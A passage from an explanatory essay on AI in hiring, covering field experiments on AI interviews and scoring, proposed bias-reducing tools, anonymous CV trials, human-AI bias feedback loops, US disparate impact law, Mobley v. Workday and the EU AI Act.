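In the largest hiring experiment, described in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview along with a standardised test and decided whom to hire. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main comparison covers 53,660 applications assigned directly to a person or the AI. Applicants whom the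 AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 18 per cent more likely to start the job, and retention was 17 per cent higher. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

These are gains for applicants in general and don't show that any gap between groups narrowed. The evidence on discrimination comes from a survey of participants. Chicago Booth, the business school, quotes Jabarian as saying reports of gender discrimination were half as common after AI interviews as after human ones. But applicants rarely know why a recruiter rejected them, and people who expect software to be neutral may report less discrimination regardless of how it treats them.

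eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7 per cent of the AI's interviews and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review its notes. Still, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

A smaller experiment measured the effect on women and minorities directly. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most of the applicants to record answers to set questions, with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same interviews on the same criteria. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher in shortlists based on the AI's scores than in those based on the recruiters'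 scores, and the share of applicants from racial minorities underrepresented in technology jobs was over 7 points higher.

The researchers also checked which scores were more accurate, because a shortlist with more women isn't necessarily fairer. A year later they looked up the applicants on LinkedIn to see who had found work, changed jobs or reached a senior position. The AI's scores generally predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, clustered together and depended too much on the answer to the first question. LinkedIn outcomes are an imperfect standard because other employers may discriminate too, but their bias against women would tend to make scores that favour women look less accurate.

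The AI tool was trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, so it is perhaps surprising that it differed so much from human recruiters. One possible reason is that two or three experts rated each training interview, which would have averaged out some individual quirks. Another is that the tool scored only a written transcript, while the recruiters heard or watched the applicants, although the results on dialect suggest that a transcript can still reveal a speaker's race. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

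Many applicants dropped out when asked to record an interview. In a control group that only had to confirm their interest, 85 per cent continued. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40 per cent completed it, compared with 68 per cent of the 94 people invited to a live video call. Men and women were equally likely to continue in the control group, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An employer that adopts recorded interviews to use AI scoring could therefore lose many of the women whom the scoring would have favoured. Since the tool needs only a transcript, it could in principle score live interviews instead.

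It is less clear whether women mind being assessed by AI. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, telling applicants that AI would score their recordings made no significant difference to how many completed them. In an earlier field experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that AI assessment narrowed the gap between men's and women's completion rates, apparently because women expected human assessors to be biased. But Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke's *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* reports an online experiment in which assessment by a language model put people off applying, women more than men. The studies used different tools and settings, so an employer would have to measure the effect among its own applicants.

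### What the successes share

The CV study shows most clearly that the benefit depends on how people design a model. Both of its models used the same interviews to predict the same outcome, yet one would have selected almost six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the other. The difference was that the model selecting more of them gave the company a reason to gather information about people it used to pass over. AI interviews may similarly help applicants with thin CVs. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from such interviews are most useful for hiring early-career technical staff, whose CVs reveal relatively little.

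In medicine, the models improved because they were trained on better labels. The knee model was trained on patients' pain instead of a grade that missed much of it, and the repaired health-risk software was trained on illness as well as cost. Exploration would not have fixed either problem, because more data with the old labels would only have made the models better at predicting those labels.

The bail and hiring studies also measured how well judges and recruiters had been doing. A 27 per cent hire rate is hard to interpret without knowing that the recruiters' rate was 10 per cent. Randomly assigning defendants to judges and applicants to recruiters made these comparisons more trustworthy, and many organisations could arrange something similar at little cost.

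A company could test the CV model by giving some interview places to the recruiters' choices and some to the model's, without telling the interviewers which were which. If the true hire rates were 10 and 27 per cent, 100 interviews for each would usually be enough to detect the difference. But they would produce only about 10 and 27 new employees, too few to compare reliably how well each group did the job. The test would have to run for much longer to show whether the model chooses better workers, and not just people the company's managers like.

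## Can AI help people decide with less bias?

While most of the models in those studies would take over part of a decision from a doctor, judge or recruiter, AI could also leave the decision with that person and help them be less biased. Lin, Hung and Huang propose many ways to do this in *Engineering Equity*. They think the effects of bias training are short-lived because implicit bias comes from several interacting mental processes, while a typical exercise works on one or two of them and treats everyone alike. Software could work on several at once and adapt to each person.

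### Twelve types of tool

The paper sorts equitech by what a tool acts on and what analysis it supplies. A tool can act on the input to a decision, such as a CV; the output, such as a rating or the wording of a job advert; or the thinking of the person who decides. It can describe the current situation, predict what will happen, prescribe an action or supply no analysis. These options combine to give twelve types, and Lin, Hung and Huang found eight of them in use in hiring.

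| | Acts on the input | Acts on the output | Acts on the person's thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | Labels applicants by sex, ethnicity and so on, to help recruiters search for a diverse pool | Shows at which stage a group is dropping out | None found |
| Predicts | None found | Estimates whether a job advert will appeal more to men or to women | Infers from top performers which qualities a job needs |
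| Prescribes | None found | Recommends a shortlist, or neutral wording for an advert | None found |
| No analysis | Hides names and other personal details | Replaces the interviewer with an automated interview | Virtual reality training in which a recruiter takes on the body of someone from another group |

The table lists products that existed in 2020 but doesn't show whether they reduce bias. The paper includes Pymetrics, which has applicants play games that measure traits such as memory and reaction speed, under three of the eight types. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, May 2026) covers a Stanford-led study of Pymetrics. Curry (2026) writes in *Stanford Study* that such screening rejected Black and Asian candidates more often.

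### Predicting a recruiter's bias

The simplest tool in the table hides personal details from every CV, which can remove information that a fair recruiter needs. If Frank doesn't know that an applicant is a woman who took family leave, he may read a period of part-time work as a failure to find a better job. Lin, Hung and Huang therefore suggest hiding only the details that would bias a particular recruiter. For Frank, this would work roughly as follows.

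1. Frank rates pairs of CVs, or of avatars on a screen, that have the same qualifications but differ in apparent sex or race.
2. Sensors record where he looks, his facial expressions and signs of stress and tiredness, which often make decisions more biased.
3. A model learns which details change his ratings and under what conditions.
4. When he assesses real applicants, the software hides those details and leaves the rest.

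In a video interview, the software could show Frank an avatar that conveys what the applicant says and feels but has fewer of the features that bias him. It could also change how Frank appears to the applicant. Interviewers who expect little of an applicant tend to be cold, and a cold interviewer can make an applicant perform worse, which seems to confirm the low expectation.

The same predictions could be used to warn Frank while he is deciding, so that he can postpone or reconsider the decision. One kind of warning builds on if-then plans, such as resolving to think "good" on seeing a Black face, which Lai and colleagues tested. Keeping several such plans in mind during an interview takes effort. Lin, Hung and Huang suggest smart glasses that detect the "if" and remind the wearer of the "then". If Frank were reminded at every interview, his associations wouldn't need to change permanently,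 so it would matter less that the effects of training fade.

Where several people assess each applicant, the software could give more weight to those who have shown less bias:

combined score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose two recruiters give a woman 8 and 7 out of 10, and Frank gives her 4. The plain average is 6.3. If Frank's rating has a quarter of the weight of the others' after tests of his ratings, the combined score is (8 + 7 + 1) ÷ 2.25, or 7.1. The method works best when panel members make different mistakes. If all three underrate women by one point, the combined score will be one point too low whatever the weights are. Lin, Hung and Huang propose adding AI systems to the panel to make its judgements more varied, which helps only if those systems haven't learned the same bias.

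They also recommend combining tools. For example, hiding some details would reduce the number of warnings, making them less likely to overwhelm Frank.

All of this depends on predicting one person's bias, and the paper acknowledges that this is difficult and that the tools need testing. Suppose Frank is shown pairs of equally qualified candidates, one man and one woman, and picks the man 60 per cent of the time. The firm would need roughly 200 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would establish only one bias in one kind of job. It wouldn't show which details on a CV cause the bias, or whether Frank behaves the same way when he knows that the applicants are real.

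### Privacy, autonomy and responsibility

Modeling Frank's bias requires a lot of personal data, possibly including his eye movements and skin conductance. Lin, Hung and Huang say it is unresolved how much of this data a company may collect, store and use. They also worry about his autonomy, because the software would shape his decisions by controlling what he sees, and he might not understand how. But they note that some nudges strengthen self-control, as health warnings may do for smokers. They recommend borrowing informed consent and the right to opt out from medical ethics. Consent is weaker protection at work than in medicine, because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. If they can refuse, the most biased recruiters may be the ones who do.

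When software contributes to a wrong decision, it can be unclear who is to blame. The paper recommends that a manager explicitly decide how much of the decision to hand over to the software, so that a human remains ultimately responsible. Responsibility can also be shared. If an engineer's negligence leads to a bad recommendation and a recruiter follows it, both are accountable.

The tools could also harm the candidates they are meant to protect. If software replaces Frank's dismissive expression with a friendly one, a candidate can't respond to the dismissal or decide she doesn't want to work for him. Lin, Hung and Huang suggest the software could alert Frank and keep a record, which senior managers could use to choose better interviewers. This would help later candidates, but the employer would then hold evidence of bias that the current candidate doesn't know about and so has little reason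 to ask for.

### Anonymous applications in practice

The simplest of these tools, the anonymous CV, has been tested in the field. A French law of 2006 required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. In 2009 the state employment agency began a voluntary trial instead. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates that trial. About 1,000 firms took part, 62 per cent of those invited. For each vacancy, the agency selected suitable applicants and then chose at random whether to send the firm ordinary or anonymous CVs. The agency removed name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children from the anonymous CVs, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network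 of economists.

Minority candidates in the trial were applicants who were immigrants, had immigrant parents, or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than other applicants' with ordinary CVs and 13 points lower with anonymous CVs. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

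Behaghel and colleagues give two reasons. The firms that volunteered were already more willing to interview minority candidates than the firms that declined, so hiding names mostly stopped recruiters from acting on their goodwill. Anonymity also removed context that had helped minority candidates. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, gaps in employment were more common among these candidates, and the firms seem to have overlooked such gaps when they knew who the candidate was. The government dropped the policy in 2015. But a compulsory scheme would have included firms that were less favourable to minorities, where hiding names might have helped. Lin, Hung and Huang cite research in which anonymous applications helped women in some settings.

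Hiding one fact can also lead employers to guess it from another. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, partly to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such policies took effect. The researchers varied whether each applicant had a distinctively Black or White name and whether he had a felony conviction.

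Among employers that had asked about criminal records, White applicants initially got 107 replies for every 100 that similar Black applicants got. After these employers removed the question, White applicants got 143 for every 100. Agan and Starr think that employers were using race to guess who had a record, and exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates. Black applicants with no record could no longer show this on the form. Evidence on employment is more mixed. The Washington Examiner's *Study: ‘Ban the Box’ Can Increase Racial Discrimination* contrasts Jennifer Doleac's finding that Black and Hispanic men without degrees were less likely to have a job after the policies with Shoag and Veuger's finding of gains for low-skilled Black workers.

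The French result supports selective masking, because the same name can help an applicant with one recruiter and hurt them with another. The American result points to a weakness in it. If software hid only the names that would lower Frank's ratings, he could infer from a missing name that the applicant was probably a woman. Hiding every name from Frank would prevent this, but he would then lose the context for all his applicants, as with ordinary masking. A neutral substitute is less conspicuous than a blank, but Frank could still become suspicious if he knew the software was altering what he saw.

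### Following biased advice

A tool that advises people will reduce bias only if they follow good advice and reject bad advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each saw a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified man, included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

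Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations that the researchers designed to look like an AI's. The table shows how likely they were to choose more White candidates than others.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
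| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| White candidates about a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. They resisted a little when it recommended only one group. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the other group. Those who took an Implicit Association Test before choosing seemed about 13 points more willing to go against racial stereotypes for some jobs, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

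The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be at work. The candidates were equally good, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a worse one, and someone with no preference might reasonably let the AI break the tie. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and none had to work with the people they chose. Still, real shortlists often contain several candidates of similar quality, and bias can have its largest effect in those cases. Lin, Hung and Huang want a person to remain responsible for each decision. That helps settle who is to blame, but this experiment suggests it won't prevent many mistakes. Brookings' *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that regulations requiring human involvement don't solve the problem.

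Shared advice could undermine panels too. If three recruiters see the same biased recommendation, they are likely to make the same mistake, and weighting their scores by past reliability will not correct that mistake.

People can also pick up a model's bias and keep it when they make judgements on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

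The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with the same three-point tilt, its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random answers with that tilt, its output was "more sad" every time. When the faces don't help predict the answer, always giving the more common answer produces the fewest errors. The bank model that approved everyone in the north of the city widened a gap in a similar way.

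A new group of people then judged the faces and could change each answer after seeing the network's. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 50 per cent of the time. By the last round, they chose it 61 per cent of the time in their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. People who saw other people's answers instead did not drift in this way. Part of the reason is that the network was more biased than the people were, but it also mattered where participants thought the answers came from. When they thought the network's answers came from a person, the last-round figure was only 55 per cent.

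Another of the experiments is more encouraging for equitech. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points while they worked with an accurate algorithm. They again answered before seeing its estimate, so they had learned from it rather than copied it. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised participants' average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to participants' usual performance, the two algorithms influenced them about equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

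The same effect appeared with a social stereotype. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85 per cent showed White men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a White man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. The researchers don't know how long such effects last, but a recruiter who uses the same software every day is exposed repeatedly.

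### Feedback to recruiters and doctors

If people follow advice in either direction, fair advice should make them fairer, and some evidence suggests it does. In the earlier field experiment by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators also saw each applicant's score from an AI tool. The researchers calculate that the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without it. The result doesn't show whether evaluators became better judges or just moved their ratings towards the AI's.

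An employer would therefore need to check the AI model itself for bias. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five leading language models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men when candidates had identical qualifications. A recruiter who relied on one of these models could adopt the same biases.

Other researchers have tested AI that prompts people to think about fairness. Macquarie University's *From bias to balance* (2026) describes a study in which 238 human resources professionals selected disabled candidates only 34 per cent of the time in complex hiring decisions, where an even choice would have been 50 per cent. The gap was much smaller in simple decisions. Generative AI that directed people to the skills the job required and pointed out fairness concerns significantly improved selection in the complex cases, while AI designed only for efficiency did not necessarily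 help. The fairness-focused AI is close to the adviser that Lin, Hung and Huang imagine, and it needs no sensors or model of the individual recruiter.

*Medical students' perceptions of AI-based feedback and feedforward on communication skills* (2025) asked students to watch a video of a student doctor talking to a patient and then gave them an AI's comments on it, such as how much of the time the student doctor had made eye contact. The students rated how much they trusted the comments and whether they would change their own behaviour in response. Feedback like this could reveal that a doctor looks less at some groups of patients than at others, but the study measured only whether students accepted the feedback and did not measure bias.

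### Minds or structures

Some philosophers think tools like these address the wrong problem. Structuralists such as Sally Haslanger argue that injustice comes mainly from social structures, including unequal schools, segregated neighbourhoods and institutional rules, and that reformers should change those before trying to change minds. On this view, even if a tool made Frank less biased, he would still be choosing among applicants who had very unequal chances to become qualified.

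Lin, Hung and Huang reply that minds and structures sustain each other, so changing one can help to change the other. A tool that detects bias in interviews could draw a company's attention to policies that exclude people, and the company might then reform them and adopt more such tools. They also cite research by Ofosu and colleagues on the legalisation of same-sex marriage in the United States. Bias against gay people was already falling before legalisation. Afterwards it fell faster in states that had passed their own laws, but rose in states where only the federal ruling applied. So a structural change can shift attitudes in either direction, perhaps depending on whether people see it as their own choice.

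This is a good answer to the view that work on individual bias is pointless. It is a weaker answer to the claim that structural reform deserves priority, because the company in the example is hypothetical and the marriage research is about how laws affect people's attitudes, which fits the case for structural reform. The French trial also supports that case, because minority candidates had more gaps in their work histories, and an unbiased recruiter who saw only the gap would still have interviewed fewer of them.

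The two sides are closer in practice than their dispute suggests, because many of the tools change the hiring procedure rather than how recruiters think. For example, a firm that tracked where minority candidates dropped out might find that it was rejecting many of them for employment gaps that had no bearing on the job. It could then stop counting those gaps against anyone.

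## What does the law count as discrimination by a model?

In the United States, rejecting applicants for gaps in their work history can be illegal even if the employer never meant to exclude anyone. This rule, known as disparate impact liability, goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test. The requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with the job. The Court based its ruling on Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, and Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991.

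Disparate treatment requires intent, which is hard to show when a program never sees anyone's sex. The program has no motives, so a court has to examine the motives of the people who built or used it. They must have adopted a policy because it would hurt a group, not merely known that it would. Nobody at Frank's firm wanted to penalise applicants from a women's college, so a woman whom the program rejected would probably have to rely on disparate impact.

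### Who has to prove what

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that criticises the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. They would work as follows at Frank's firm.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, here the program, causes a disparate impact on women.
2. The firm shows that the program is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
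3. If the firm succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step is usually to compare selection rates. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Frank hired 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, so his ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, which is below the threshold.

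The CV screening study by Li and colleagues is a harder case. The company interviewed about 5 per cent of applicants, so the racial shares imply the following interview rates, with the four-fifths ratio in brackets.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 3.5% (0.60) | 5.9% (1) | 4.9% (0.82) |
| Ordinary model | 1.6% (0.22) | 7.1% (1) | 4.8% (0.68) |
| Model with bonus | 9.1% (1) | 5.8% (0.63) | 3.7% (0.40) |

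All three models fail, but the one with the bonus fails because of its effect on White and Asian applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel reads *Griggs* as protecting majority and minority groups equally, so in its view those applicants could sue too.

The four-fifths rule is only a rough screen. If a firm picks five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but picking one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If it picks 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 45 per cent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes the rule, although the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Courts therefore look at statistical significance as well.

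Frank's firm would have trouble with the second step. Its program predicts what Frank would have decided, so high accuracy shows only that it imitates him well. Employers have traditionally used a validation study to prove that a test is job-related, for example by showing that people with higher scores do better work. But the firm has performance records only for the people Frank hired, so even a study done honestly would leave out most of the applicants the program is meant to judge.

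Machine learning should make the third step easier, because a developer can train many models on the same data and compare them. How much easier depends on what "equally effective" means. In the CV study, a Black applicant who challenged the recruiters' screening could offer the bonus model as an alternative that found better candidates and selected more Black applicants. If the applicant challenged the ordinary model instead, the employer could refuse the bonus model because its estimated hire rate was five points lower.

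### When the correction is itself discrimination

An employer that finds a gap between groups may want to adjust its model differently for each group, but that can be disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

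The 1991 law also bars employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. If a screening score counts as such a test, separate thresholds for each group are illegal in hiring, even if they would close a large gap between groups.

The law is less clear on reweighing. The developer uses sex when training the model, but the finished model scores everyone by the same formula. In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. A defender of reweighing can argue that training is a form of design. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, arguing that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

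On that view, a firm with two equally accurate models might break the law by choosing one because it selects more Black applicants. This is hard to reconcile with the third step, which penalises a firm for refusing that kind of alternative. The safest corrections are probably those that a firm has a separate business reason to make. For example, Frank's firm could train its model on job performance instead of Frank's decisions. The firm wants to predict performance, so it would have a reason to make this change even if the change did nothing for women.

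### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate impact as far as possible. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its Title VI rules, which cover organisations that receive federal money. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Labor Department did the same in July 2026.

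The opinion on Title VII followed on 9 June 2026, in answer to a question from the EEOC's chair. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach was unconstitutional and that disparate impact should be used only to detect probable intentional discrimination. It proposed changing each of the three steps.

| Step | What the opinion would require |
|---|---|
| Causing the impact | Applicants must show from the start that the specific practice, and not outside factors, causes the gap |
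| Business necessity | The practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job |
| Alternative | Applicants must prove that it works just as well, including on cost |

Under these changes, Frank's firm might win the case without ever checking whether high scorers were better workers, because a program that ranks CVs by education and experience is at least plausibly related to the job.

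National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. Title VII itself has not changed, and applicants can still sue. The opinion does not affect the separate federal law on age discrimination.

OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has deleted references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. But in June the White House had renewed approval for record-keeping under the guidelines until 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026), so an employer that stopped keeping selection data now would be taking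 a risk.

### The argument over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will quietly hire by quota. It also objects to the burden of proof that the guidelines place on employers. A validation study must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items, depending on its type, which few small firms could manage.

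Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that the existing legal test, whether a tool measures what the job requires, is the right one. In *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), the National Women's Law Center accuses the Justice Department of ignoring fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991.

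In *Griggs*, the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, which counts against the view that disparate impact doctrine is only about intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the finding was doubtful, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

For learned models, though, the opinion's critics have the better argument. A law that covers only probable intent will miss most cases in which a model learned from its data to disadvantage a group. The worry about quotas is a stronger objection to group-specific cut-offs than to asking an employer to show that its software predicts good work.

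### State and city laws

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states defended disparate impact in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call it constitutional and say that the president and federal agencies cannot rewrite state laws or acts of Congress. California's attorney general issued the guidance in California to remind residents and businesses that these protections still apply (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

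Some states and cities also regulate hiring software directly.

| Place | Since | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2023 | Employers need a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, must publish a summary and must notify candidates |
| California | October 2025 | State discrimination law covers automated decisions; employers keep records for four years, and bias testing, or its absence, can count as evidence |
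| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use postal codes as a proxy for a protected group, and must disclose their use of AI |

New York City's audits report selection rates and ratios by sex and race, but the city sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants could use that figure as evidence in a discrimination claim.

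### Mobley v. Workday

Most employers buy their screening software, which raises the question of whether the vendor is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology uses only qualifications, not traits such as race or age. But a program can discriminate by a trait it never receives as data, as Frank's program did with sex.

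Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the main claims to proceed in July 2024. Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents, and she reasoned that companies had plausibly handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which left the case resting on disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Court filings put the number of applications rejected through Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion, though that figure does not show how many of the rejections were based on an AI score.

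Workday then argued that the age law's disparate impact rule protects employees but not applicants. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately. The age claim may be the most secure part of the case, since the Justice Department's opinion does not cover age.

*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling of 22 June 2026. Lin let claims under California law go ahead even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, the company can be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such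 as medical leave. According to HR Dive, the plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software discriminates. On a motion to dismiss, the judge asks whether the complaint would support a legal claim if everything in it were true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the tools caused a disparity across many employers and very different jobs, and Workday can then defend the tools as job-related.

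They will have to do so without Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The ruling encourages vendors to test for bias, because they can do so without creating evidence for their opponents. But it also means that vendors, who are best placed to know whether their tools are biased, may never have to disclose what they find.

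### The European Union's AI Act

European law also bans unjustified indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone is harmed. These duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare.

Article 10 requires the developer of such a system to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The second duty would cover files like Frank's even if they contained no errors. The Act doesn't set a four-fifths rule or other numerical limit, so the developer still has to choose a measure of fairness.

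A developer can't check for racial bias without knowing or estimating people's race, but European privacy law generally forbids processing data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The developer may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex, age and nationality are not specially protected data, so Amsterdam did not need such an exception to reweight by nationality.

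These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare. The Commission also proposed extending the exception for sensitive data to AI systems that are not high-risk. The exception lets a company find out whether its model disadvantages a racial group, but does not authorise the company to treat applicants differently by race to fix the problem.

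## What does it mean to treat data as an ethical object?

A company can obey all these laws and still wrong the people in its data. Suppose Frank's firm promised rejected applicants that it would destroy their CVs, then kept them and used them to train a model that passed every fairness test. The applicants would still have a complaint, because the firm broke its promise. People who treat data as an ethical object generalise from cases like this, claiming that anyone who collects, labels, keeps or releases data about people has duties to them, however accurate or fair the resulting model is. On this view, Frank's firm could wrong applicants just by storing their old files, even if no one lost a job as a result.

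The philosopher Luciano Floridi defends a much stronger view. In his information ethics, everything that exists, considered as a body of information, has some minimal moral worth of its own, though other considerations can easily outweigh it. Deleting a dataset would then need a little justification for the dataset's own sake. On the weaker claim, deleting Frank's files could wrong only a person, such as a rejected applicant who needs them as evidence in a discrimination case. Defenders of that claim therefore have to explain what a company owes the people in its data, and why.

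### Consent and dignity

Medical and psychological researchers need informed consent from the people they study. This rule goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which was a response to Nazi experiments. It rests on human dignity and on people's control over information about themselves. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) argues that computer scientists eroded the rule when they began copying photographs from the web in bulk. Prabhu and Birhane list six large image collections and report that none contains any images collected with consent.

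One of the six was 80 Million Tiny Images, which sorted 79 million small pictures under about 76,000 nouns. Its creators had reported that 23 per cent of the pictures, or about 18 million, contained people. They took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words that includes racial slurs, so some photographs were filed under slurs. The creators withdrew the collection in 2020, after the press reported on Prabhu and Birhane's audit.

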